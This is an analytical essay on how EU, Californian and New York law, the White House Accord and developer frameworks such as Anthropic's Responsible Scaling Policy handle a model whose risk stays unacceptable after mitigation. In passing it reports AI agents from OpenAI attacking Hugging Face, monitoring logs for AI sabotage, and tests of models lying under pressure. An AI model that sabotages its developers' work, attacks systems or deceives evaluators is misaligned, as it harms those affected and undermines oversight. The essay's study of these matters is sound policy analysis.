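The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, summarises step 4 as a "go/no-go" decision. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, puts more weight on the mitigations a developer must add after finding a risk unacceptable. Under either description, the developer usually adds mitigations, passes the next assessment and goes ahead. In a shortfall, the developer has no better mitigations to add, so repeating the assessment gives the same result. It may not proceed until someone finds a stronger measure or new evidence that the danger is smaller.

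This commitment covers all four acts a developer might have to stop, because "development" includes training and a recall ends service. But the remedies in step 4 mostly concern the market. The chapter does not specify how a developer should halt a training run or what it should do with the weights afterwards.

### Who judges, and what the Commission can do

The main weakness of the European rule is that the developer sets its own limit. It could write that a model in the highest tier is acceptable once a listed set of mitigations is in place. The adequacy standard would then become the same as the best-available standard. The only safeguard against this is the duty in step 2 to justify the method, and its strength depends on how closely officials read the justification. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an example framework for companies to adapt to the new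 laws, but warned that it did not believe the text "reduces risks to acceptable levels".

One exemption is based on marginal risk rather than absolute risk. A signatory need not apply the chapter's security measures to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download, because thieves would gain little from stealing it. The chapter has no similar exemption from Commitment 4, so a developer cannot pass step 4 merely by pointing out that a rival has released a model just as dangerous.

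Signatories must send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model before placing it on the market, including their reasons for finding the risk acceptable. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties for these models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a provider to add mitigations or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that deliberately or negligently breaks the rules, or ignores such a demand, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

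These powers matter most for companies that have not signed the Code. Article 55 does not expressly forbid them to release a model whose risk stays above the acceptable level, but the Commission can take the model off the market without having to name a mitigation the company should have used.

The Act less clearly covers a model that its developer never releases. It defines a provider partly as one that places a model on the EU market, so a Californian developer that uses a model only on its own computers can argue that the Act does not apply. A recital, part of the law's introductory explanation, states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, but recitals guide interpretation and do not create duties on their own.

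### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. The central provision, in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, requires such a developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, mitigations and the security of unreleased weights. One of the ten is reviewing the adequacy of mitigations when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company.

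SB 53 requires a developer to describe a review of whether its mitigations are adequate, but does not specify what the developer must do if they fail that review. It also does not require the best known mitigations. The developer only has to explain how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", which is a lower standard than the European state of the art.

Because the law requires a developer to "comply with" its own framework, a company that promises not to deploy a model above a 1% risk breaks state law if it deploys one at 2%. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation. But the developer may change its framework. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, and no official has to approve either. A company that expects to exceed its limit can therefore raise the limit before the launch. The law also gives companies a reason to word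 their promises vaguely, because a strict promise carries a greater risk of a penalty.

SB 53 limits what a developer can hide. A developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results before or when it launches a new model, though it may redact information to protect trade secrets or public safety. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months. It may release a model that it estimates has a 2% risk of catastrophe, but it may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, such as telling the public that the risk is 0.5%.

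In SB 53's opening findings, the California legislature declares that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025). The bill's penalties do not apply to this statement of intent. An earlier draft would have required independent audits from 2030, but lawmakers dropped them to address opponents' concerns, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

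There is a case for a law this light. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that lawmakers who act too early may lock in rules that do not work, while those who wait may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence for better rules, and the companies hold much of the expertise. That is a good reason to collect information before setting a number for L, but a weaker reason to omit any duty to stop when a developer's own evidence shows that the risk exceeds the limit the developer set.

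### New York's RAISE Act

New York briefly had a stronger rule in the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. The original section, preserved in Counsel Stack's *Transparency requirements regarding frontier model training and use*, required "appropriate safeguards" against an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". A separate subsection prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create such a risk. Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, from certain kinds of model behaviour.

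This was an adequacy standard, and the developer did not have the final say on L, because a court would have decided whether the risk was unreasonable if the attorney general sued. A developer with excellent safeguards could still have lost, since the ban applied to the risk that deployment created. The ban did not cover training. Because it covered only "unreasonable" risk, a developer could probably also have argued that the model's benefits justified the danger, much as in a public nuisance case.

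On 27 March 2026, Hochul signed amendments that removed the ban, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms. She had made the amendments a condition of approving the original act. The amending bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaces the whole article with one modelled on SB 53. Counsel Stack's copy of the old section gives an effective date of 19 March, so the ban may have been in effect for eight days. The amendments moved the act's start to 1 January 2027, when the replacement text applies.

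The new version requires a framework that describes "in detail" how the developer handles much the same subjects as California's law covers. A developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for later violations. The original maximums were $10 million and $30 million.

One sentence in the amended act forbids large developers to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless they have filed a disclosure statement and paid their share of the regulator's costs. The statement identifies the company, its owners and its contacts. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. The regulator can write further rules, and the act specifically mentions rules on reporting and publication. The act also leaves duties under other laws intact, so a developer that complies with it can still be liable for negligence.

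### Newer rules and the White House Accord

Illinois adopted a similar law in July 2026. It is the first state to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The framework and audit duties start on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law firm Wilson Sonsini says the auditor checks compliance with the act's framework requirements. Such an audit can catch a developer breaking its promise to stop, but it doesn't require a developer to make that promise.

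In September California passed two laws on AI auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that one sets criteria for organisations that verify AI systems and the other creates a register of auditors by 2029. Neither sets a limit on risk. State-set safety standards and a power to order an emergency shutdown were still only recommendations in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published on 18 November.

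No federal statute sets an acceptable-risk limit for frontier models either. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* describes a June 2026 executive order that gives the government access to the most advanced models 30 days before their public release. Officials might find a serious danger in that time, but early access alone gives them no standard for refusing a release.

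The White House Accord on Super Intelligence creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. President Trump called the one-page document "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members, and refers vaguely to future laws or regulations.

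The Accord could still have a small indirect effect. If a signatory falsely told the public that it had installed the Accord's controls, California could treat the claim as a violation of SB 53, which prohibits misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk.

### One model under each law

The developer in the opening example has a limit of 1% and a risk of 2% after the best known mitigations. Public use accounts for 1.3 percentage points of that risk, and theft and internal use account for the other 0.7. Suppose the developer also earns $20 billion a year, has signed the European Code, and plans to release the model in Europe, California and New York in February 2027. To allow for errors in its estimates, it accepts a risk only if the estimate is at most 0.5%, half the limit.

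| Rule | May it release the model? | What it risks by releasing anyway |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, under the Code | No | A fine of up to $600 million and removal from the market |
| SB 53 | Only if its framework allows it | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act as first signed | Almost certainly not | Up to $10 million for a first violation |
| RAISE Act as amended | Only if its framework allows it | Up to $1 million for a first violation |
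| White House Accord | Yes | No legal penalty |

In California and New York, whether the release is lawful depends on the wording of the developer's framework. Releasing at 2% risk is unlawful if the framework says "we will not deploy above 1%", but lawful if it says "we will apply the best known mitigations and publish the remaining risk". The developer could also replace the first promise with the second in January and publish its reasons. Even if it left the first promise in place and broke it, California's maximum penalty for one violation would be less than half an hour of its revenue.

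Under the Code, cancelling the release would not be enough, because the remaining 0.7% is within the 1% limit but above the 0.5% that the safety margin allows. The developer would have to bring its estimate down to 0.5% or less by restricting its own staff's use of the model, improving its security or deleting the weights. It could also lawfully revise its limit, but unlike in California, it would have to answer to an authority that can take the model off the market, and justify the new limit to it as acceptable.

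## What developers have promised to do when mitigations fall short

California already holds large developers to the safety frameworks they publish, and New York will do so from January, so the wording of a developer's promise can decide whether it may go ahead. The broadest promise is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each company agreed to set thresholds at which it would regard severe risks from a model as intolerable unless adequately mitigated. It would develop or deploy the model further only if it judged that the residual risk would stay below those thresholds. If mitigations could not keep the risk below them, the companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

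This standard requires mitigations to be adequate, and it covers training as well as release. The text has no exception for a company whose rivals continue training or releasing models.

However, the commitments are voluntary, and each company chooses its own thresholds. In Seoul, the signatories agreed to set risk thresholds, which correspond to L, and promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would meet their commitments by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Most of the frameworks rely instead on capability thresholds, with mitigations attached to each. A developer can apply every mitigation listed in such a framework without asking whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

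### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. The policy defined "AI Safety Levels", modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. More capable models would reach higher levels, which required stronger security and stricter controls on use. Anthropic wrote that this scheme implied a commitment to pause scaling, or delay deployment, whenever its ability to build models exceeded its ability to comply with the safety procedures. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

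Strictly, that commitment applied when the required measures were missing, not when they were in place but too weak. But Anthropic described the policy's purpose more broadly. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens by calling the original policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep risks below acceptable levels. A reader would conclude from this that Anthropic had accepted the adequacy standard.

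The second generation of the policy, from October 2024, also planned for safeguards that were not ready in time. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), the company would first look for interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some of a model's answers. If none was good enough, it would replace the model with a weaker one, or delete the weights if the problem was security. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until the required security was in place.

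Both generations had an exception. In version 1.0 it covered only an "extreme emergency". Anthropic's example was a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, when AI could help with the defence. The company might then loosen its own restrictions, in consultation with governments.

Version 2 turned this exception into a competitor clause, which makes a developer's safety duties depend on what its rivals do. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, compares the two texts. Under the second, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of its capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. The rival no longer had to be a bad actor, and the catastrophe no longer had to be imminent. In return, Anthropic would press the US government to regulate the risk.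 Williams and Freund conclude that after this change all of Anthropic's commitments were conditional in principle. But the clause was in a footnote, and the first page still carried the unconditional sentence about not training or deploying.

Anthropic could also change the requirements. On 14 May 2025, it narrowed the security standard for its third safety level so that it no longer covered theft of model weights by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected at that level. Anthropic reasoned that the relevant danger was large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a method of bypassing the filters than from theft, and that few employees could steal the weights. That may be right, but a company that writes its own list of required safeguards can always shorten it to meet a launch date, and outsiders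 will struggle to tell whether it had a better reason.

### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) abandoned the idea that the company would keep the absolute risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. Anthropic argued that the overall danger depends on many developers, and that if a careful one paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

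The new policy lists mitigations in two columns. One contains Anthropic's own plans, which it expects to carry out whatever its rivals do, and the other contains recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone. For AI that could automate AI research, the company plans include ambitious security research and comprehensive logs of its development work, which other AI systems would search for signs of sabotage. Under the more demanding industry recommendations, a developer should make a strong argument that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own and that they will not make any user, even a team backed by a leading state, significantly more likely to cause one.

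The industry column requires an argument about the risk that remains, so it is an adequacy standard. The company column lists things to do, so it is closer to the best-available standard, though somewhat weaker. Anthropic promises to maintain certain existing protections and to work towards "ambitious, yet achievable" goals published in a separate roadmap, but it does not promise to apply the most effective mitigations known. The goals are not hard commitments, and a goal that has to be achievable cannot by itself require Anthropic to stop.

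Williams and Freund point out that the default has also changed. Under version 2, Anthropic's default was strong future safeguards, which it could lower if competitors lacked similar ones. Under version 3, it starts with weaker safeguards and must strengthen them only if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. The change matters most when Anthropic knows little about its competitors. Without evidence about them, the strong safeguards stayed in force under version 2, but Anthropic may now proceed. It expects that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

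Version 3.0 of the policy removed radiological and nuclear risks and all mention of cyber operations, which had been under assessment but were never a formal category. Because the policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, it cannot require a pause over them, though the company could still choose to pause.

After complaints about the wording, Anthropic issued version 3.1 in April. Anthropic stated that it remained free to pause development whenever it thought appropriate, as it had been under version 3.0. In the text, it also wrote that it "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer even when none of its commitments required it. Freedom to pause is compatible with either standard, since no one had suggested that Anthropic was obliged to keep training.

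Later revisions mostly concern oversight. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold Anthropic to its public mission, the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports. The Trust must also approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapon. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July and which Anthropic still listed as its current policy on 2 December 2026, does not restore the implied promise to pause. One clause of the threshold for automated research is now slightly harder to meet. Version 3.1 required only that the current trend "could lead" to even faster progress, but Anthropic now requires that this "seems likely".

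### Three commitments that depend on competitors

Anthropic kept part of the duty to delay. An appendix to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) describes three situations in which the company accepts further duties. The first two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research.

1. **Anthropic in the lead.** Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead.
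2. **Competitors with strong safety measures.** Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It will then match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, as far as it can judge, and will delay until it does.
3. **A competitor with a better mitigation.** Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor's mitigation is significantly better than its own, and could adopt it at similar or lower cost. It will make a significant effort to match the result, but will not necessarily delay anything.

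The commitment requires a company in the lead to delay until its model is safe enough, but only while it keeps its lead. If Anthropic is five months ahead and needs eight months to make its model safe enough, the duty to delay lapses after five months at most, because the delay uses up the lead, even though the risk is still too high. A company two years ahead could have time to finish the work, but frontier developers are rarely so far apart.

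In the second situation, Anthropic's duty is to match other companies, which is an adequacy standard only if those companies' arguments are sound. The third commitment is a best-available standard limited by cost. It has no effect when mitigations fall short, because no company then has one good enough to copy.

There is a large gap between the first two situations. Suppose Anthropic has one close rival with weak safeguards. Anthropic is not in the lead, and its competitors do not all have strong safety measures, so neither duty to delay applies. The public is also in most danger in this situation. More competitors make the second duty even less likely to apply, because a single careless one removes it. If each of four rivals has an independent 80% chance of being able to make a strong argument, the chance that all four can is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Anthropic would also need strong evidence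 about each of them.

Conditional promises can reinforce each other once one developer has acted. If every developer adopted the second commitment and all but one had strong safety measures, the last would have to catch up. But if no developer had them, the commitment wouldn't require anyone to start. Anthropic hopes that developers who invest in demonstrating their safety will help prevent a race to the bottom, but this requires at least one company to act before its own commitment obliges it to.

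These commitments may soon apply. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in an amendment to the prospectus for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold for automated research. It based this determination on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models" (filing quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier, the company had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The threshold covers a doubling in the pace of AI progress that automation has plausibly helped to cause, and Anthropic may count an expected doubling as well as an observed one.

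A model can cross the threshold without its mitigations falling short. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by mid-July, but agreed with the company that their catastrophic risk was low. Anthropic's disclosure does mean that it expects models to which the duties to delay apply. Whether it will have to delay depends on its rivals. Anthropic did not identify these future models in the filing or say when it expected them, and it told investors that it was still evaluating the implications.

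### Proceeding despite a high risk

When neither duty to delay applies, version 3.1 allows Anthropic to proceed at high absolute risk. But every three to six months, the company must publish a risk report that estimates the absolute risk left after mitigations and explains whether the benefits justify it. It must also acknowledge when it thinks a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the marginal risk is small because other companies' models are just as dangerous.

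The developer in the opening example, with a limit of 1% and a risk of 2%, shows how this works. Suppose its rivals already expose the world to a 10% chance of catastrophe, and its own release would raise that to 10.3%. Under the Seoul commitments it must stop. Under Anthropic's policy it could continue by arguing that 0.3 percentage points is a small addition, but it would have to admit to the 2%. Once a company decides that the industry-wide risk is high and relies even partly on a marginal-risk argument, its report must also cover:

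- how its models and mitigations compare with those of its competitors;
- what part the comparison played in its assessment;
- the benefits of keeping its models in service or pushing the frontier further;
- what it has done to warn the public and to encourage regulation.

Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, approve a risk report and tell the board and the Trust afterwards. But if marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to proceed, the board and the Trust must both give explicit approval. Version 3.4 keeps these rules.

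The requirement is a real check, because an executive would have to persuade two other bodies, in writing, that a high risk is worth imposing. But the Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgement calls about how to interpret the policy, presumably including whether marginal risk has played a "major" role or a minor one. Mowshowitz (2026) also writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company's founders and employees can together overrule the Trust, which he thinks looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

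The policy also doesn't set a level of risk that the board and the Trust must refuse. They could approve a 2% or 20% risk if they found the benefits large enough and the marginal risk small enough. In effect, Anthropic has replaced L with a weighing of risks against benefits, like the one Germany's Federal Court of Justice required of car makers. But that court expected a manufacturer to weigh all of its own product's dangers, and is very unlikely to have let one discount the dangers of its airbags because other companies were already selling airbags with the same dangers.

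### How the other frameworks compare

Four other developers have published frameworks that deal with a shortfall in different ways. Companies revise these documents often, so the table gives the date of each version.

| Developer and version | What happens in a shortfall | Competitor clause |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.1 (April 2026) | It must delay only if it has a significant lead, or if every close rival has strong safety measures and it has not matched them | Yes |
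| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | It may not deploy a High-capability model without sufficient safeguards, and must halt development of a Critical one until it has set safeguard standards for that level | Yes, under strict conditions |
| Google DeepMind, version 3 (September 2025) | It may not make the model generally available until an internal body accepts the safety case | Yes |
| Meta (February 2025) | It must withhold a high-risk model, and stop developing a critical-risk one if it cannot mitigate the risk | Not as such, but its critical threshold depends on what the model "uniquely" enables |
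| xAI (August 2025) | It may shut down a system that would materially and unjustifiably raise the chance of catastrophe | None stated |

Meta's rule looks like the strictest because it requires Meta to stop development outright, but it applies only when a model would uniquely enable someone to carry out one of the catastrophic scenarios that Meta lists. If a rival's model already enables the same attack, Meta can argue that its own model does not do so uniquely, and it needs no separate exception for competition. A company can in this way keep to the wording of the Seoul commitments and still continue development alongside a dangerous rival.

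OpenAI's competitor clause is the most carefully limited. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its requirements. But it must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Anthropic's earlier clause could apply when a rival was only on track to pass a threshold, and it did not require Anthropic to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

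The last of OpenAI's conditions matters if several companies have such clauses. Without it, A could loosen its safeguards because B's are weak, and B could then loosen its own further because A has done so. If each has to remain more protective than the other, they cannot both use the clause to loosen their safeguards. But the condition does not limit the total risk. If a rival's safeguards leave a risk of 10%, safeguards that leave 9% meet the condition, even if L is 1%. OpenAI would then have to rely on its judgement that the extra harm is not meaningful, which is an argument about marginal risk.

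Google DeepMind's clause is broader and less precise. The company describes some mitigations as recommendations to the whole industry, because they would protect society only if everyone adopted them, and it warns that its own adoption of the framework may depend on whether others adopt similar protocols. It does not specify how many others would have to do so, or what it would do instead. Its first framework, in May 2024, was firmer about delay. If a model reached a warning level before the right mitigations were ready, Google DeepMind would put deployment or development on hold, or introduce further protocols to keep the model from reaching the dangerous capability without those mitigations.

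xAI, now SpaceX's AI division, is unusual in publishing numbers. It will deploy a model only if the model answers fewer than 1 in 20 of a set of forbidden questions about matters such as biological weapons, and lies less than half the time in a test of honesty under pressure. These limits are easy to check, but they measure behaviour in tests and not the risk of catastrophe. A model that lied in 49% of the honesty test would pass. If one forbidden answer is enough to make a weapon, a failure rate just under 5% might leave a very large risk, and a developer that satisfied both limits would have no duty under them to consider it.

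The European Union's Code of Practice has no such clause for the decision to proceed. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the Code in 2025, and xAI signed its Safety and Security chapter. Anthropic addresses its legal duties in separate compliance documents, so its RSP can permit something that its European obligations forbid.

### The dispute over version 3

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on Anthropic's new policy, defended it on the day of its release in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some readers. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But he conceded that people could easily have thought the company was making commitments it could not later abandon.

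One of his arguments, as Williams and Freund summarise it, is that the old pledge distorted Anthropic's assessment of risk. Declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold would trigger very expensive mitigations or even a pause, so Anthropic, whose own staff made that judgment, had a reason not to declare it.

Anthropic's record shows how much room there was for such pressure. On 10 February 2026, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of a junior researcher. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to make a full case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Anthropic admitted that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like". Because of that doubt, it published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold.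 This does not prove that the February judgement was biased, but an incentive would have the most influence on a close and subjective judgement.

Events in November support Karnofsky to some extent. Anthropic declared the new threshold met based on a forecast, even though METR had reported five days earlier that most of the relevant researchers, both at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the mid-July models had not crossed it. A company may find it easier to admit that it has reached a dangerous level if it then faces a list of research projects rather than an automatic pause. But legal risk could also explain the declaration, which appeared in a share prospectus, where a company risks lawsuits if it leaves out important facts. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

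Karnofsky also argues that the old policy required things no company could do. RAND, a research institute, has defined five levels of security for model weights. The fourth is meant to withstand theft by states, and Karnofsky says the fifth is not currently possible. If a safety argument depends on security that nobody can provide, the developer's mitigations fall short, and the old policy would have required the developer to pause for an unknown length of time.

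A company that cannot secure a model can still comply by not training it. The real objection is to the consequences of stopping, which again depend on what competitors do.

Critics were more troubled by what Anthropic had led people to believe. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic's essay subtitled "A Matter of Trust", lists a promise not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous among the abandoned commitments. The essay discusses whether Anthropic broke its promises and whether it had benefited from people who relied on them. It also notes that Karnofsky did not work at Anthropic when the company made those promises.

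The critics can cite Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped to draft the first policy. His October 2023 essay, *RSPs are pauses done right*, argued that commitments to pause at specified capabilities were a more practical way to get a pause than a call for everyone to stop at once. People who supported or joined Anthropic on that understanding could reasonably feel that the company had later changed the terms. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding commitment and failed to correct it. The policy's text allowed Anthropic to revise it, but a promise that the company may withdraw when keeping it becomes burdensome is much weaker than the one many people thought they had.

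Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but came to view it more favourably. They describe three options Anthropic had. It could have kept the pledge and paused when necessary, losing its place at the frontier. It could have kept the pledge and then used the competitor clause to escape it, which would have given it a reason to understate its marginal risk. Or it could have dropped the pledge, explained why, and published more about the dangers. They prefer the third because they think being honest about constraints is better than keeping "commitments that won't be followed in practice".

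This candour is valuable because a regulator or a voter can respond to a company that admits it may proceed at an unacceptable risk, but not to one that quietly expects to use a footnote. However, the argument relies on a prediction of Anthropic's conduct, which the promise was partly meant to change. Professor Procrastinate should perhaps decline the review if he knows he will never write it, but if accepting in public would shame him into writing it, that prediction was wrong. Williams and Freund acknowledge this effect. They think the old pledge made deploying an inadequately protected model more damaging to Anthropic's reputation, and that a report admitting to unacceptable risk will not cause the same outcry. They worried less than others about the change because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause.

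There were also options between a full pledge and none. Williams and Freund suggest minimum spending on the roadmap's safety goals, or requiring board approval for any model above a certain capability. Anthropic could also have promised a pause of fixed length, say three months, whenever it found a shortfall. Such a promise would not satisfy an adequacy standard, because the risk might still be too high when the pause ended. But a company could keep it without giving up its place among the leading developers, and rivals and governments would have clear notice of the danger.

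The authors also fear that other companies, many of which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, will copy the weaker commitments without the added reporting. They argue that if only collective action can solve the problem, as Anthropic reasons, the company should campaign harder for laws that bind everyone. Karnofsky had thought sufficient regulation unlikely.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) describes an October roadmap in which the company planned policy proposals on the speed of AI research as well as on dangerous releases. Mowshowitz read the prospectus that month and concluded that Anthropic would not slow frontier AI development on its own. In a November essay, Amodei outlined a law that would limit the speed at which AI systems improve themselves, and announced first steps that Anthropic would take without waiting for the law.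 Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that these steps included a pause in the general release of new advanced models. But Amodei's essay also called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful systems first.

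## Whether one developer's restraint lowers the total risk

When a developer stops, it removes the danger from its own models, but the public still faces the danger from everyone else's. Anthropic and Amodei argue that if one careful company stopped alone, the total could stay the same or even rise. The wording in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is cautious: a lone pause "could result in a world that is less safe". The argument has four premises:

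1. Rivals will build equally capable models whether or not the developer stops.
2. Rivals will be less careful.
3. A careful developer at the frontier makes its rivals safer.
4. It would lose that influence if it stopped.

This is an argument about marginal risk. In version 3.1 of its policy, Anthropic describes such reasoning as keeping in mind the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". That description is hard to reconcile with the claim that a careful developer makes its rivals safer. If Anthropic's conduct can change the risks its rivals pose, those risks are not entirely unavoidable, and Anthropic might raise them as well as lower them.

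Anthropic relies on marginal risk for only some of its arguments. The misalignment section of its *Risk Report* (August 2026) addresses absolute risk, using claims about the company's own models, such as that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The argument about rivals becomes important when a developer can no longer make such claims.

### Evidence for and against the premises

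The premise that rivals will build powerful AI anyway is easiest to believe when they are close behind. Amodei refers to "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. But the number of programmes does not show how many of them could succeed.

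Even if rivals are certain to succeed eventually, the timing matters. Amodei wrote in September that developers could greatly reduce the risk if a coordinated slowdown gave them "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, and they used that time for alignment research. A lone developer that delayed the frontier by three months would achieve less, but the delay would still have some value.

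Amodei warns against treating the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face as one company's failure, though Anthropic could cite it as evidence that its rivals are less careful. He says that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that every frontier developer should act as if the attack had happened to it. The claim that rivals are less careful is more plausible for the authoritarian states he also fears. The effect of a developer's departure therefore depends on who would take its place. If its customers and researchers would move to a company with similar safeguards, its departure would not make the average frontier model much more dangerous.

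Amodei uses the term "Race to the Top" for the process by which a careful developer makes others safer. In his November essay, he says this does not mean building safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. Anthropic publishes safety techniques that other companies can adopt, and its risk analyses help the public oversee the industry. It also competes for staff. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few recruits do so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

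There is some independent evidence that practices spread. Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have adopted safety frameworks since Anthropic published the first one in 2023, and they say such frameworks served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the European Union. More recently, Anthropic committed in September to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and later that month the White House Accord called for outside evaluators across the industry. But governments were also pressing for frameworks, as the Seoul commitments show, and publishing a framework does not show that risk has fallen. Weak practices can spread too, and Williams and Freund fear that Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its framework will.

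The evidence that a developer loses its influence by stopping is mixed. Anthropic fears losing its ability to do safety research, but Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong, so a developer that trained nothing stronger could still learn a great deal from the models it has. However, Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about today's dangers. Research on today's models could similarly become outdated within a few years.

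Stopping may itself also influence other developers. Williams and Freund think a pause would have credibly signaled that Anthropic takes the risks seriously, and that it could have prompted collective action. Eadicicco and others reported that Anthropic has since announced pauses in training and in the general release of advanced models, so there is now a little evidence about how rivals respond.

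### How the risks combine

Even if all four premises are true, stopping could raise or lower the total risk. Suppose a developer's model carries a 2% risk of catastrophe. Its rivals have a 90% chance of building a comparable system, which would carry a 5% risk. If the developer stops, the total risk is 0.9 × 5%, or 4.5%.

If it proceeds, the total depends on how the dangers combine. In one case, each system is a separate danger. Suppose the developer's presence at the frontier cuts its rivals' risk from 5% to 4%. The total is then

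1 − (1 − 0.02) × (1 − 0.9 × 0.04) ≈ 5.5%.

The developer has raised the total risk by proceeding, even though it is safer than its rivals and has made them safer too. To leave the total unchanged, it would have to cut their risk from 5% to about 2.8%, a reduction of more than 40%.

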